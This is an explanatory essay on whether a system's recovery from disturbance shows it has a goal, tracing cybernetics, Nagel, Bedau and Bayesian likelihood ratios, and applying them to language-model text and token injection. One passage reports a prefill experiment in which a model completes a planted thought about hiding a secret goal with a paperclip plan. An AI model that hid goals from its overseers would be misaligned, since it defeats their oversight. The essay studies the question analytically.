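# Recovery from disturbance as evidence of goals, and why attractors also recover

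## What recovery from a disturbance is taken to show

A system recovers from a disturbance when it returns to a state after being pushed away from it. Engineers and philosophers have treated recovery as a mark of purpose since the mid-twentieth century, although things with no purpose also recover. AI researchers now look for recovery in the text that language models write.

A room has a thermostat set to 20 °C. When somebody opens a window in January, the temperature falls to 17, the heating comes on, and within the hour the room is back at 20. A marble flicked up the side of a bowl from the bottom also returns to where it began, after rocking back and forth a few times. Graphs of each system's distance from its resting state would look much the same: a jump, then a decline to zero. Yet most people would say that the thermostat keeps the room at 20 on purpose, if only in a weak sense, while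 hardly anyone would say that the marble wants to be at the bottom.

The inference is that if a system returns to a state after a disturbance, it was aiming for that state. An early version comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, which in 1943 defined purpose as the correction of error. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau describes the idea common to such theories as a tendency to maintain some state despite external or internal disturbances. Bedau objects that a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl also fits this description.

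### States, disturbances and returns

A disturbance is a change to a system that the system's own workings did not produce, such as an open window, a flick, or a sentence inserted into someone else's paragraph. Recovery is the return afterwards. To identify it, an observer has to decide in advance which quantity to measure, how close is close enough, and how long to wait. A heated room that has returned to 20 °C is back at its earlier temperature, but some gas has been burnt. The choice of criteria matters more with text, since a story that returns to its subject almost never returns to the same words.

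Provisionally, a system pursues a goal when its actions depend on what would bring about a certain state, so that it responds to different obstacles with different actions. This definition makes a thermostat a borderline case, which is roughly right.

An equilibrium is a state in which a system stays if nothing disturbs it, though it may not return there after a disturbance. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is in equilibrium, but the lightest touch makes it roll off and it doesn't come back. An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances. For a marble in an upright bowl, the attractor is resting at the bottom. For a clock's pendulum, it is a cycle, the steady swing, because the clock's spring brings the pendulum back to the same swing from different starting positions.

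An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all states from which a system ends up in that attractor. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* compares attractors to lakes and basins to the land that drains into them. Rain that falls on either side of a ridge ends up in different lakes, and near the ridge a small gust can change which lake it reaches. So a marble knocked over the rim of a bowl does not come back, which shows only that the push was large enough to move it out of the basin.

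A computer program gives a case with no physical forces in it. The essay *The ground of optimization* describes a few lines of code that find the square root of two. The code starts from a guess, works out the slope of a function that is lowest at the right answer, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. If somebody pauses the program and replaces the current guess with 3, the next step starts to correct the change, and given enough time the program prints exactly the digits it would have printed anyway. (The essay passes over what happens with a guess of −3. The same steps then lead to minus the square root of two, a second attractor with a basin of its own.)

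Most things do not recover from a disturbance. In the essay's example, moving one billiard ball a few inches while the others are in motion makes the balls come to rest somewhere quite different. Similarly, a nudged satellite has no tendency to resume its old orbit. Recovery impresses people because, compared with these cases, it looks like the work of something that cares where it ends up. A marble in a bowl is a harder comparison, because it returns to the bottom after a push without having any goal.

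### How a language model writes, and how to interrupt it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write its basic operation as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. The tokens so far are called the context. In a chat, the context consists of any opening instructions, everything the user has typed and everything the model has already written.

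To generate text, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the network again on the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation. It matters for the study of recovery because every token in the context alters the probabilities of all the tokens after it, whether the model or someone else wrote it.

Temperature controls how often the model samples a token other than the most likely one. The network gives each candidate a raw score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If the best candidate scores two points higher than another, it is about 7 times as likely at temperature 1, about 55 times at temperature 0.5, and less than 3 times at temperature 2. Near zero, the model almost always picks the top candidate. At higher settings, two runs from the same context soon diverge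 by chance, even without a disturbance.

Token injection means inserting text that a model did not choose into its output and letting the model continue from there. Researchers call the injected text a prefill when it opens the model's turn in a conversation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The user asked what set the model apart from other AI assistants, and the prefill began a private thought about taking care not to reveal a secret goal. The model completed the thought with a plan to make paperclips.

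The closest parallel in ordinary computing to injecting words into a context is overwriting the guess in the square-root program. The program soon loses all trace of the number typed in, but the injected words stay in the context and the network keeps processing them. A text therefore recovers by explaining the disturbance away, contradicting it, or changing the subject.

### The network and the character

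If a text recovers, we still need to specify whether the recovery would be evidence of the network's goal or the character's. The network is the trained system that turns a context into probabilities. The character is the speaker the text portrays, such as a pirate, a detective, or the polite default Assistant that most users meet. One network can write any number of characters, including several in the same scene.

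Marks and colleagues illustrate the difference with a short story. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that David has been quietly seeking for himself. To continue the story plausibly, a network has to predict what a man with that ambition would do, and in the continuation David writes a lukewarm reference. David has the ambition in the same sense that any character in a novel has ambitions. Marks and colleagues regard the Assistant as the same sort of character, refined by later training. They are willing to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, but warn that it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network. The paperclip plan fits this view. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training would have encouraged that aim, and think it likely that the network drew on stock stories about AI to fill in a secret that the prefill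 had already mentioned.

Shanahan and colleagues go further and hold that the underlying simulator (the network together with the sampling procedure and user interface) has no goals of its own. They also show that a character may not have made a choice it appears to have made. In their example, a user asks a model to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, and at the end asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last answer, the model sometimes names a different object that is equally consistent with every earlier reply, because it had never settled on one. Likewise, before concluding that a character has returned to its goal, one should ask what in the context or the network's computations could have maintained that goal.

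Researchers disagree about how sharply the network can be distinguished from the character. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has some agency beyond the character, and describe two opposed views. In one, the network is a creature that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons, and in the other it is an engine that only runs the simulation. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) raises a different doubt. The first stage of training rewards accurate prediction, but the later stage typically adjusts only the Assistant's lines and often rewards them for their results. A network trained this way might come to treat the Assistant's words as its own actions rather than as one more part to predict. If so, a goal that the Assistant shows could also belong to the network. The case is much weaker for a pirate that a user invented in one line.

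A character can affect a text only through the words the text gives it. Those words enter the context and change what is likely to come next, including whether the character appears again. A character steers text toward its own continuation if its lines depend on this effect, so that they make its further appearance more likely and change as the threat to its appearance changes.

Suppose a story has followed a detective around a harbour town for twenty pages when somebody injects a sentence that puts her on a ship to Lima and makes the harbour master the main character. Three pages later she is back. Three different explanations would predict her return. The first is that her lines brought her back. She bribed the ship's mate, and if the injected sentence had put her in hospital, she would have telephoned the harbour master instead. The second is that twenty pages about a detective make more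 pages about her likely, as they would in most novels. The third, which falls between these, is that her goal within the story is to solve the case. Pursuing that goal tends to keep her in the story as a side effect, without any line depending on whether she goes on being written.

### How much a return is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on the problem. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

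posterior odds = prior odds × P(return given a goal) / P(return given no goal)

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone disturbs the system, that it has a goal, and the posterior odds are the same odds after it has come back. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures all the evidence the return provides about whether the system has a goal.

If a system with the goal would return with probability 0.9 and a system without it with probability 0.3, the ratio of the two probabilities is 3, and seeing a return triples the odds that the system has the goal. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, which raises the probability from 10 to 25 per cent. If the system without the goal would also return with probability 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10 per cent, however striking the return looks. For both marbles and text, a recovery is evidence of the goal only when this ratio is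 above 1.

In the first case, a failure to return is stronger evidence against the goal than a return is for it. The chance of failure is 0.1 with the goal and 0.7 without it, so a failure divides the odds of the goal by seven. In the second case, a failure doesn't change the odds either.

Repeating the same test may add little evidence of a goal. Suppose the figure of 0.3 means that three in ten goalless systems have an attractor in the right place and always return to it, while the other seven never do. Any goalless system that returns once will then return every time, so a second disturbance of the same kind cannot raise the odds that the system has a goal, though a different kind might.

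*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds the same comparison into a formal method. A "device" is anything an observer describes by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is anything the observer describes by the goal it acts to achieve. Each side of the ratio is the probability of the behaviour averaged over many candidate descriptions, weighted by how plausible each was to begin with. If agent and device are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a system is an agent is the agent average divided by the sum of the two averages. The "no goal" side therefore covers every goalless mechanism that might produce the behaviour, and one plausible mechanism that makes a return nearly certain can pull the ratio down towards one.

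Their informal examples, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, show what else the ratio depends on. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and the wish does not. The full path is therefore better evidence than the fact that the stone landed. For a thermostat, "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple, so neither description is much better. The difference is much larger for the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its numerical weights. Calling a system an "agent" in this sense means that the description predicts its behavior better, but does not establish that the system contains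 a plan.

The experimenter can influence the ratio by choosing the disturbance. *The ground of optimization* describes a ball in a valley, first alone and then with a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom. If the ball is pushed uphill, it comes back down in both cases. If a barrier is placed across the slope, the ball alone stops against it, but a capable robot lifts the ball over. If the robot succeeds nine times in ten and the ball alone gets past one time in twenty, the ratio for that disturbance is 18.

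For text, the hard part is estimating the denominator, which is how often the detective would reappear if nothing in the story or the network were aiming at her return. The estimate has to allow for repetition loops, in which repeated text makes its own further repetition more likely. The hypothesis in the numerator also has to be specific. It is probable before any test that the text portrays a detective who wants to solve her case. The claim that her lines depend on whether she will go on being written is much stronger, and much less probable at the outset.

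## Purpose as behaviour corrected by its own error

The idea that purpose consists in correcting errors grew out of a gunnery project. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as a system's action to close the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow then developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), their seven-page article, sorts all behaviour, animal and mechanical, into classes, including purposeful behaviour.

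Machines that correct their own errors were already very old by 1943. The earliest on record, according to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, is a water clock that Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic, built in Alexandria in the third century BC. The clock needed a steady flow, so he kept the water in its tank at a constant level with a float valve, like the one in a flush toilet. When the level drops, the float drops and opens the valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve shuts. The claim that the same description fits a person reaching for a glass was new in 1943.

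### Four divisions of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe an object only by its inputs and outputs. An input is any outside event that changes the object, an output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and behaviour is any change of the object relative to its surroundings. Because they leave internal structure to a separate kind of study, the same classification can cover torpedoes and cats, which have almost nothing in common inside.

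"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy of its own output, perhaps from a store it filled earlier. It is passive if the energy comes directly from the input or stays outside the object throughout. A thrown stone is passive. So is a marble flicked up the side of a bowl, since its motion comes from the flick and from gravity, and the question of its purpose never arises. But the test also makes a soaring bird passive, which is the paper's own example, because the bird rides on moving air, and birds do soar to places they want to reach.

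Active behaviour then divides into purposeful and purposeless. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies. A roulette wheel doesn't, and its makers took care that it shouldn't. A gun may serve somebody's purpose, but its owner can equally well fire it at random, so reaching a goal is no part of how a gun works. A clock fails as well, because its movement is orderly but leads to no final condition. The clock is the most interesting of these cases, since a pendulum clock recovers its swing after a nudge. Under the 1943 definition that recovery is no sign of purpose, because a swing that goes on indefinitely is not an end state. (The article's other word for purposeless behaviour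 is "random", which hardly suits a clock.)

Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase "may be interpreted" makes their definition vague, and even "operationally largely meaningless", but they keep it because of what happens in voluntary action. Someone who decides to take a drink chooses to bring the glass to the mouth, but does not choose which muscles to contract or in what order. They argue that when an experimenter stimulates the motor regions of the brain, the muscles move but no purpose is activated. They conclude that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. This argument supports the claim that the drinker has a purpose much more strongly than the claim that the torpedo has one. The definition does not settle whether the torpedo has a goal or only behaves in a way that lets an observer describe it as having one.

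Purposeful behaviour divides further according to whether signals from the goal modify it while it is under way. The torpedo keeps receiving signals from the ship, such as engine noise, and turns accordingly. A snake striking at a frog probably cannot use such signals, because the strike is too fast for a nerve impulse to travel from the eye to the brain and out to the muscles. Yet the article also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to exclude the snake's strike. The two statements are compatible if the snake needs a signal from the frog only to aim, before the strike begins.

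Rosenblueth and colleagues use "teleological", the traditional term for explanation by ends, only for behaviour that feedback controls as it happens. Teleology had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. A homing torpedo avoids this problem because it turns in response to where its target is now.

The last division is between predictive and non-predictive feedback. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be. The cat predicts one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone, and shooting with a bow or a sling takes more. A bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, because scent gives it information about distance but not about movement over time. Rosenblueth and colleagues speculate that part of the difference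 between humans and other mammals lies in how many such predictions a nervous system can combine. Prediction also affects which quantity is suitable for measuring recovery. An observer who recorded only how far the cat was pointing away from the mouse would find a persistent error even in the best hunters, because they aim ahead of the mouse.

### A control loop in numbers

Engineers used the word "feedback" in two senses. In positive feedback, part of a device's output returns to it with the same sign as the original input and adds to it, as when a microphone held too close to its loudspeaker howls. Rosenblueth and colleagues set this sense aside in their 1943 article because positive feedback enlarges a signal without correcting anything. They kept negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the device does next and restrains outputs that would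 carry it past the goal.

Suppose a room is 8 degrees below its target, and at each step the heating makes up half of whatever gap remains. The gap goes 8, 4, 2, 1, then a half, and so on. It never quite reaches zero, but theories of this kind do not demand that it should. As Bedau describes them, they require only that a system approach its goal in this gradual way or oscillate around it. If eₙ is the error at step n and k is the fraction of it that the heating corrects, then

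eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − k·eₙ = (1 − k)·eₙ

Each step multiplies the error by the same number, 1 − k, which here is one half.

Now compare a heater on a fixed timetable, which adds 4 degrees, then 2, then 1, then a half, without measuring anything. In an undisturbed room the two heaters produce identical temperatures, and no amount of watching would tell them apart. Then, when the gap is down to 2 degrees, somebody opens a window for a moment and the room loses another 4. With feedback, the gap goes from 6 to 3 to 1.5 and on down. On the timetable it goes from 6 to 5 to 4.5 and settles at 4, exactly the amount that went out of the window. Only the disturbance shows which heater responds to the error. The feedback heater also needs no information about windows, since the size of the present gap is enough to determine the next correction. (A room that leaks heat all the time is harder, and engineers often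 handle it with controllers that accumulate past error.)

Feedback can also increase the error. The table shows the error for several values of k in a system that can both heat and cool. A negative error means the room is too warm.

| Fraction corrected (k) | Error at successive steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Steady approach |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | Overshoots, then settles |
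| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | Swings without end |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | Swings grow |
| −0.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 | Positive feedback: the gap widens |

The errors in the last two rows have the same sizes. A correction that is too strong drives the room away from its target as quickly as positive feedback does, but the room alternates between too hot and too cold.

Delay can do the same damage even when the strength of the correction would otherwise be ideal. With k equal to 1, the heating should remove the whole error in a single step. Suppose, though, that the room has been 8 degrees too cold for some time and each correction uses the reading from one step earlier. The error then runs 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, and then repeats for as long as the heating stays on. Because each correction responds to an old error, it sometimes pushes the room away from the target temperature. Any stronger correction with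 the same delay makes the swings grow. This may be what the 1943 article means when it says that badly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation (damping is whatever makes swings die down).

The article's example is a machine that steers toward a moving light. If it overshoots badly when the light moves, it receives an even stronger stimulus to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and finally misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder of movement at rest. But when the patient tries to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the glass swings more widely as it gets nearer, and the water spills. From this similarity, they conjectured that the main function of the cerebellum is to control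 the feedback in purposeful movement, though a similarity between two patterns of movement is weak evidence for a claim about brain function.

The patient also shows that a failure to recover can come from a poor controller as well as from the absence of a goal. He plainly intends to drink, and on their account the error does control his hand, yet the hand does not settle on its target. In the odds calculation for recovery, clumsiness lowers the probability of a return given a goal, so each failure is weaker evidence against a goal.

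### Taylor's objections and the car that follows a man

Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) brought the article many more readers. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the article had become more important than anyone could have foreseen in 1943, and he examined it closely in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). One of his objections is that the article defines behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings, so a still object behaves whenever things move around it, as a boulder would beside a busy road. The objection is correct but only slightly weakens the article, because its first division of behaviour sets aside objects that supply no energy, such as the boulder.

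Taylor's more serious complaint is about the word "correlation". The article's definition of a goal depends on this word, but the article uses it only once and never explains it. Taylor assumes the ordinary meaning, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. But when any process stops, the object stands in some relation to the things near it. A stone that rolls downhill and stops against a wall, for example, is in a definite relation to the wall. If any such relation is enough, every final state is a goal, and some other criterion is needed to decide which states should be called goals. Taylor suspects that, for inanimate objects, people supply this criterion by tacitly bringing in human purposes.

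Taylor also paraphrased negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. This omits the goal from which the 1943 version measures error. Without a goal, the description also fits a marble rolling up the side of a bowl, because the slope opposes its climb.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor with some exasperation in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (October 1950). Taylor had attacked their criteria for purpose, their definition of behaviour, their use of "correlation", their distinction between the vague and the general, and even their statement that a system may reach a final condition. They remarked that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in the article he was criticising.

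*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a passage from their reply in which a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if suitable mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver. They expect the answer to be none, because the car goes left when the man dodges left, and the same account of error and correction applies whether a human or a machine is steering.

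This is persuasive for the chase itself, but the example holds fixed most of what would distinguish the two drivers. Suppose the man turns round and the driver recognises her own brother. She may well brake, whereas the mechanical controls will carry on unless someone has built them to respond to brothers. Her steering depends on beliefs and wishes that can change, even if the two cars took the same path up to that moment. Taylor's own position moved in this direction. He granted that the reply had cleared up some difficulties and that he should have said what he took purpose to be. His new account drew on belief and desire in a broad sense, so that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair. A defender of the 1943 article can answer that such beliefs still show in behaviour, provided that the observer varies more than the position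 of the man being chased.

### From signals to persistence and plasticity

The phrase "signals from the goal" was also a problem because, as the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out, many purposeful acts have no goal object that could emit signals. Wright repeats his examples in *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*: a man gropes in the dark for matches that are not there, and a rat keeps pressing a lever for food after the psychologist has stopped supplying pellets.

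The 1943 article offers a partial answer, since it also describes the error as the difference between the object's present state and the final state. A thermostat uses this kind of difference when it compares a reading with a setting, and it needs no signal from a room that is already at 20 °C. One could also say that the missing pellet is the error that keeps the rat pressing. But the setting is inside the thermostat, and whatever corresponds to it is inside the rat. Repairing the definition this way therefore requires looking inside the object, while the official method examines only inputs and outputs.

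Later philosophers mostly still judged purpose without examining a system's internal mechanism, but they changed the test. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), R. B. Braithwaite dropped signals and looked at results under different conditions. A system's behaviour from a given starting state is plastic toward a goal, in his sense, if at least two different sets of circumstances it might meet lead to chains of events that end in that goal. More such sets make it more plastic. In a phrase that Wright quotes, Braithwaite called this "persistence towards the goal under varying conditions".

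A requirement of two sets of circumstances is easy to satisfy. Wright observes that a lump of clay dropped from a fixed point hits the same spot on the floor in still air and between two draughts that cancel out. Scheffler's objection is harder to answer by requiring more sets of circumstances. A cat crouches in front of an empty mouse-hole. It would catch a mouse if one were there, and it would get a bowl of cream if one were within reach. The definition therefore gives no reason to say that the cat is waiting for a mouse and not for cream. This is a new form of Taylor's worry about picking out the goal.

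Experiments can sometimes separate one candidate goal from another. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water over the course of a day. In a lake, light varies along with other things that might matter to the plankton, but an experimenter with artificial lamps can change the light alone. Wright held that such tests show the goal of the movement is a constant level of light, and he thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that what a behaviour tracks can differ from what it is good for.

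Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) aimed at a single account of goal-directedness for people, organisms without intentions, and machines. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, took up that aim. In his early version, a system is directed toward a state if, whenever a change in one part would take it out of that state, other parts change to keep it there. A house with an automatic furnace fits this definition well, but a dog pawing at the door of a room it will never escape does not fit, even though it is trying to get out. Nagel's definition requires success, but as Wright complains, trying does not entail succeeding.

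By 1977 Nagel described goal-directed systems by two properties. Plasticity now meant reaching the same end state from different starting points or by different paths. Persistence meant adjusting, within limits, to disturbances that would otherwise prevent the system from reaching that state. The properties often occur together, but the 1943 examples show that they need not. A frog can catch flies at different positions, so its strike is plastic. If the fly moves after the strike has begun, the frog misses, so the strike is not persistent. The heater on a timetable has neither property.

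The standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. In Bedau's account, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. A long drink raises the proportion and heavy sweating lowers it, and in either case both rates change to bring it back. The system is plastic because it can return to 90 per cent from above or below, with different contributions from the two organs. It is persistent because, if a second drink interrupts a correction, the rates change again and the level still returns. The difference from 90 per cent drives the correction, as the difference in temperature does in the heated room.

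Neither property requires the path to be predictable. Braithwaite and Nagel both built determinism into their definitions, which Wright argues was a mistake. A system that used a quantum randomiser to choose among several good routes would still be plastic as long as it got round the obstacles. If determinism were required, a system that chose its steps by chance, such as a language model sampling tokens, could not have a goal.

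The biologist Ernst Mayr accepted that feedback often helps an organism reach an endpoint despite disturbances, but he thought feedback only made the process more precise and did not make it goal-directed. He held that a process is goal-directed because a program, laid down by evolution and sometimes modified by learning, starts it and encodes where it should end. On this view, a salmon swimming back to its home stream has a goal because it follows such a program. Nagel objected that some programmed responses, such as the knee reflex, have no goal, and that people must judge whether an animal is after something from its behaviour, since nobody observes the program. Okasha finds the second argument unconvincing because it confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. That seems right. Persistence and plasticity can therefore be good evidence of a goal without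 being what it is to have a goal. Such evidence can also mislead, as Nagel recognised when he added a further condition to exclude the marble in the bowl.

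## Why a marble in a bowl also returns

A marble returns to the bottom of a bowl because of gravity and friction. When the marble is away from the bottom, part of its weight pulls it along the surface toward the lowest point. Physicists call this pull a restoring force. Without friction, the marble would roll through the bottom, climb the far side to the height it started from, and repeat this forever. Friction with the bowl and the air turns some of its motion into heat on each pass, so each climb is shorter than the last and the marble eventually settles at the bottom.

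Most bowls are roughly parabolic near the bottom, which means that the slope steepens in proportion to the distance from the centre. The pull grows in the same proportion and is twice as strong at 8 centimetres as at 4. If x is the marble's distance from the bottom, m its mass, κ the strength of the pull per centimetre and γ the amount of friction, then

m × acceleration = −κx − γ × velocity

The minus signs mean that the pull opposes the displacement and friction opposes the motion.

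Now fill the bowl with syrup. Friction is so strong that the marble never gathers speed. It creeps back at a rate proportional to the pull, and therefore to its distance from the bottom, so in any fixed interval it covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If a is that fraction, then

x(t+1) = (1 − a)·x(t)

Suppose the marble starts 8 centimetres out and covers half the remaining distance every ten seconds, so that a = 0.5. Its distances at ten-second intervals are 8, 4, 2 and 1 centimetres. The heated room that closed half its temperature gap at each step produced the same numbers, and its formula was the same with different letters.

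Neither overshoot nor a second disturbance distinguishes the marble from the feedback heater. Without the syrup, the marble overshoots. If each swing carries it half as far from the bottom as the last, its turning points are 8, −4, 2, −1, which is also the record of a heater that corrects one and a half times the error. A second disturbance did distinguish the feedback heater from the heater on a fixed timetable, but the marble responds to one as the feedback heater does. If the marble is in syrup, 2 centimetres from the bottom, and somebody pushes it out another 4, it goes from 6 to 3 to 1.5, just as the room did after the window opened. For an observer who has only the figures, they are equally probable under either mechanism, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

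### The equilibrium problem

Bedau uses "equilibrium system" for anything that tends toward a steady state, whether a state of rest or a regular cycle such as the swing of a frictionless pendulum. Equilibrium systems are both persistent and plastic, so they pass the behavioural tests for a goal. Some have goals, such as the system that regulates water in the blood, but a great many do not. Bedau uses "the equilibrium problem" for the task of finding a condition that excludes the goalless ones.

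Nagel admitted in 1977 that without some further condition the label "goal-directed" would apply to "well nigh all processes", and would therefore be superfluous.

One response is to accept that marbles have goals, and Tugby (2024) asks in *Teleology* why we should not. Braithwaite and Nagel allowed that systems can be persistent and plastic to different degrees, depending on the range of changes they can absorb. A marble in a bowl might then have a goal to a lower degree than a homing missile. Tugby suspects Rosenblueth and Wiener would have agreed, since in their reply to Taylor they seem to count a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful.

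Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree does answer Nagel's complaint, just as "hot" is a useful word even though everything has a temperature. But this scale puts things in the wrong order. If the range of disturbances is what counts, a boulder in a valley five kilometres wide ranks above any thermostat, and a marble becomes more goal-directed when it is put in a bigger bowl. Looking for more interesting disturbances does not obviously help. Lee and McShea, in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe a homing torpedo that follows the noise of passing whales off its course and turns back toward the target ship when the noise stops. A steel ball that a passing magnet drags up the side of a bowl also goes back when the magnet has gone.

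Bedau adds that if every equilibrium system had a goal, faulty systems would have the wrong goals. Suppose a thermostat's dial has slipped, so that the thermostat holds a room at 35 °C when the dial reads 20 °C. The thermostat is persistent and plastic with respect to 35 °C, so on the permissive view 35 °C is its goal and it is working perfectly despite the slipped dial.

He also considers the idea that a persistent and plastic system has a goal only if people are interested in the state it reaches. Goals would then depend on people existing, and an animal that nobody ever discovers would have none. Interest isn't enough either. A gambler who has bet on a marble cares whether it gets back to the bottom, but this gives the gambler a goal without giving the marble one.

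### Self-powered things that settle

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) excludes the marble more quickly by requiring purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy for it. But this requirement does not exclude every goalless thing that settles into a stable state, because some have their own power source, such as a battery.

In *Dynamics of a self-propelled particle in a harmonic trap*, Dauchot and Démery (2018) put a toy robot called a Hexbug Nano into a parabolic antenna dish about 60 centimetres across and 5 deep. The toy is 45 millimetres long and weighs 7.5 grams with its battery. A motor makes it vibrate 115 times a second, and the shape of its twelve legs turns the vibration into forward motion at about 10 centimetres a second.

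In the dish, the toy settles into one of two kinds of motion. It may circle the centre, sometimes reversing direction. Or it may point straight up the slope and stay at one height, drifting a little to the side. The equation that Dauchot and Démery use for its movement is the marble's equation with one more term:

m × acceleration = F₀n − γ × velocity − κr

Here F₀ is the strength of the toy's push, n is the direction it points, and r is the toy's position relative to the centre. A toy facing directly outward stands still at a distance of F₀/κ from the centre, where its push and the pull of the slope cancel. No part of the model measures where the toy is.

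Which motion occurs depends mainly on how readily the toy's body turns to face the way it is moving. If it turns quickly, the toy circles. If it turns slowly enough, the climbing position is stable, meaning that the toy's distance and heading recover from small disturbances. A weaker push has the same effect as slower turning, so the toy changes from circling to climbing as its battery runs down. For toys with enough inertia, both motions are stable under some conditions, and the starting state determines which one occurs, as it does for two bowls side by side. *Micellization in active matter of asymmetric self-propelled particles* (2023) reports similar trials with a single robot in a parabolic dish. Started from different places and headings, the robot showed the same two main kinds of motion, along with some intermediate cases.

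The climbing toy meets every part of the 1943 definition that the marble fails. It supplies its own energy and ends in a definite spatial relation to another object, the dish. Unlike the marble, it needs power to hold its position, just as a room in January needs heating to stay warm. In the equation, switching off the push moves the resting place to the centre. Yet hardly anyone would say that the toy is trying to stay at that height.

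Dauchot and Démery also turned off the toy's motor and shook the dish. Changing the strength of the shaking produced the same transition between circling and climbing. Under the 1943 classification, the toy's behaviour is active when the battery drives it and passive when the shaker does, although it settles in the same two ways. The energy source is therefore a poor guide to whether something that settles has a goal.

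The energy requirement has no clear counterpart in text generation. A computer uses power for every token, whether the story is returning to its detective or wandering off. A flick gives the marble energy that then runs down, but injected words supply no such energy. By an energy test, all generated text would count as active, so the test would exclude nothing. One could ask instead how much the later text depends on the injected words and how much on the network and the earlier context. The answer would be useful, but it would not exclude the marble, because the flick does not determine where the marble settles either.

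### Nagel's extra condition and Bedau's pendulums

Nagel relied on the marble's simplicity to exclude it. Following Sommerhoff, he required the variables governing a goal-directed system to be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. He was less clear about which variables he meant. Bedau tries several interpretations and revisions of this requirement, and for each he looks for a pendulum that meets it or a genuinely goal-directed system that doesn't.

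On the simplest reading, the condition requires at least two independent variables to govern the system, which excludes an ideal marble or pendulum. But a pendulum whose weight hangs from a rubber band meets it if the band's length changes with the air temperature, because nobody can work out the temperature from the strength of gravity. A pendulum that hangs from a balloon also has two independent variables, since changes in air pressure alter the balloon's height and, very slightly, the pull of gravity. Neither pendulum has a goal. Air resistance and changes in length affect almost every real pendulum, and a slowly melting marble would also meet the condition, so it excludes few real systems.

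Bedau next counts only the forces that bring a system back. This excludes the rubber and balloon pendulums, which gravity alone returns, but blood regulation still qualifies because both the kidneys and the muscles contribute. His counterexample is a pendulum with a steel weight and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism are independent, and both draw the weight to its lowest point, so the pendulum meets the criterion even though adding a magnet does not give it a goal.

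Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated does not distinguish the magnetic pendulum from the kidneys and muscles. If coordination means that one controls the other, the requirement excludes the pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, since the concentration of water in the blood controls each of them directly and neither controls the other. If responding to a shared signal is enough, gravity and the magnet are coordinated too, because the pull of each along the weight's path depends on where the weight is.

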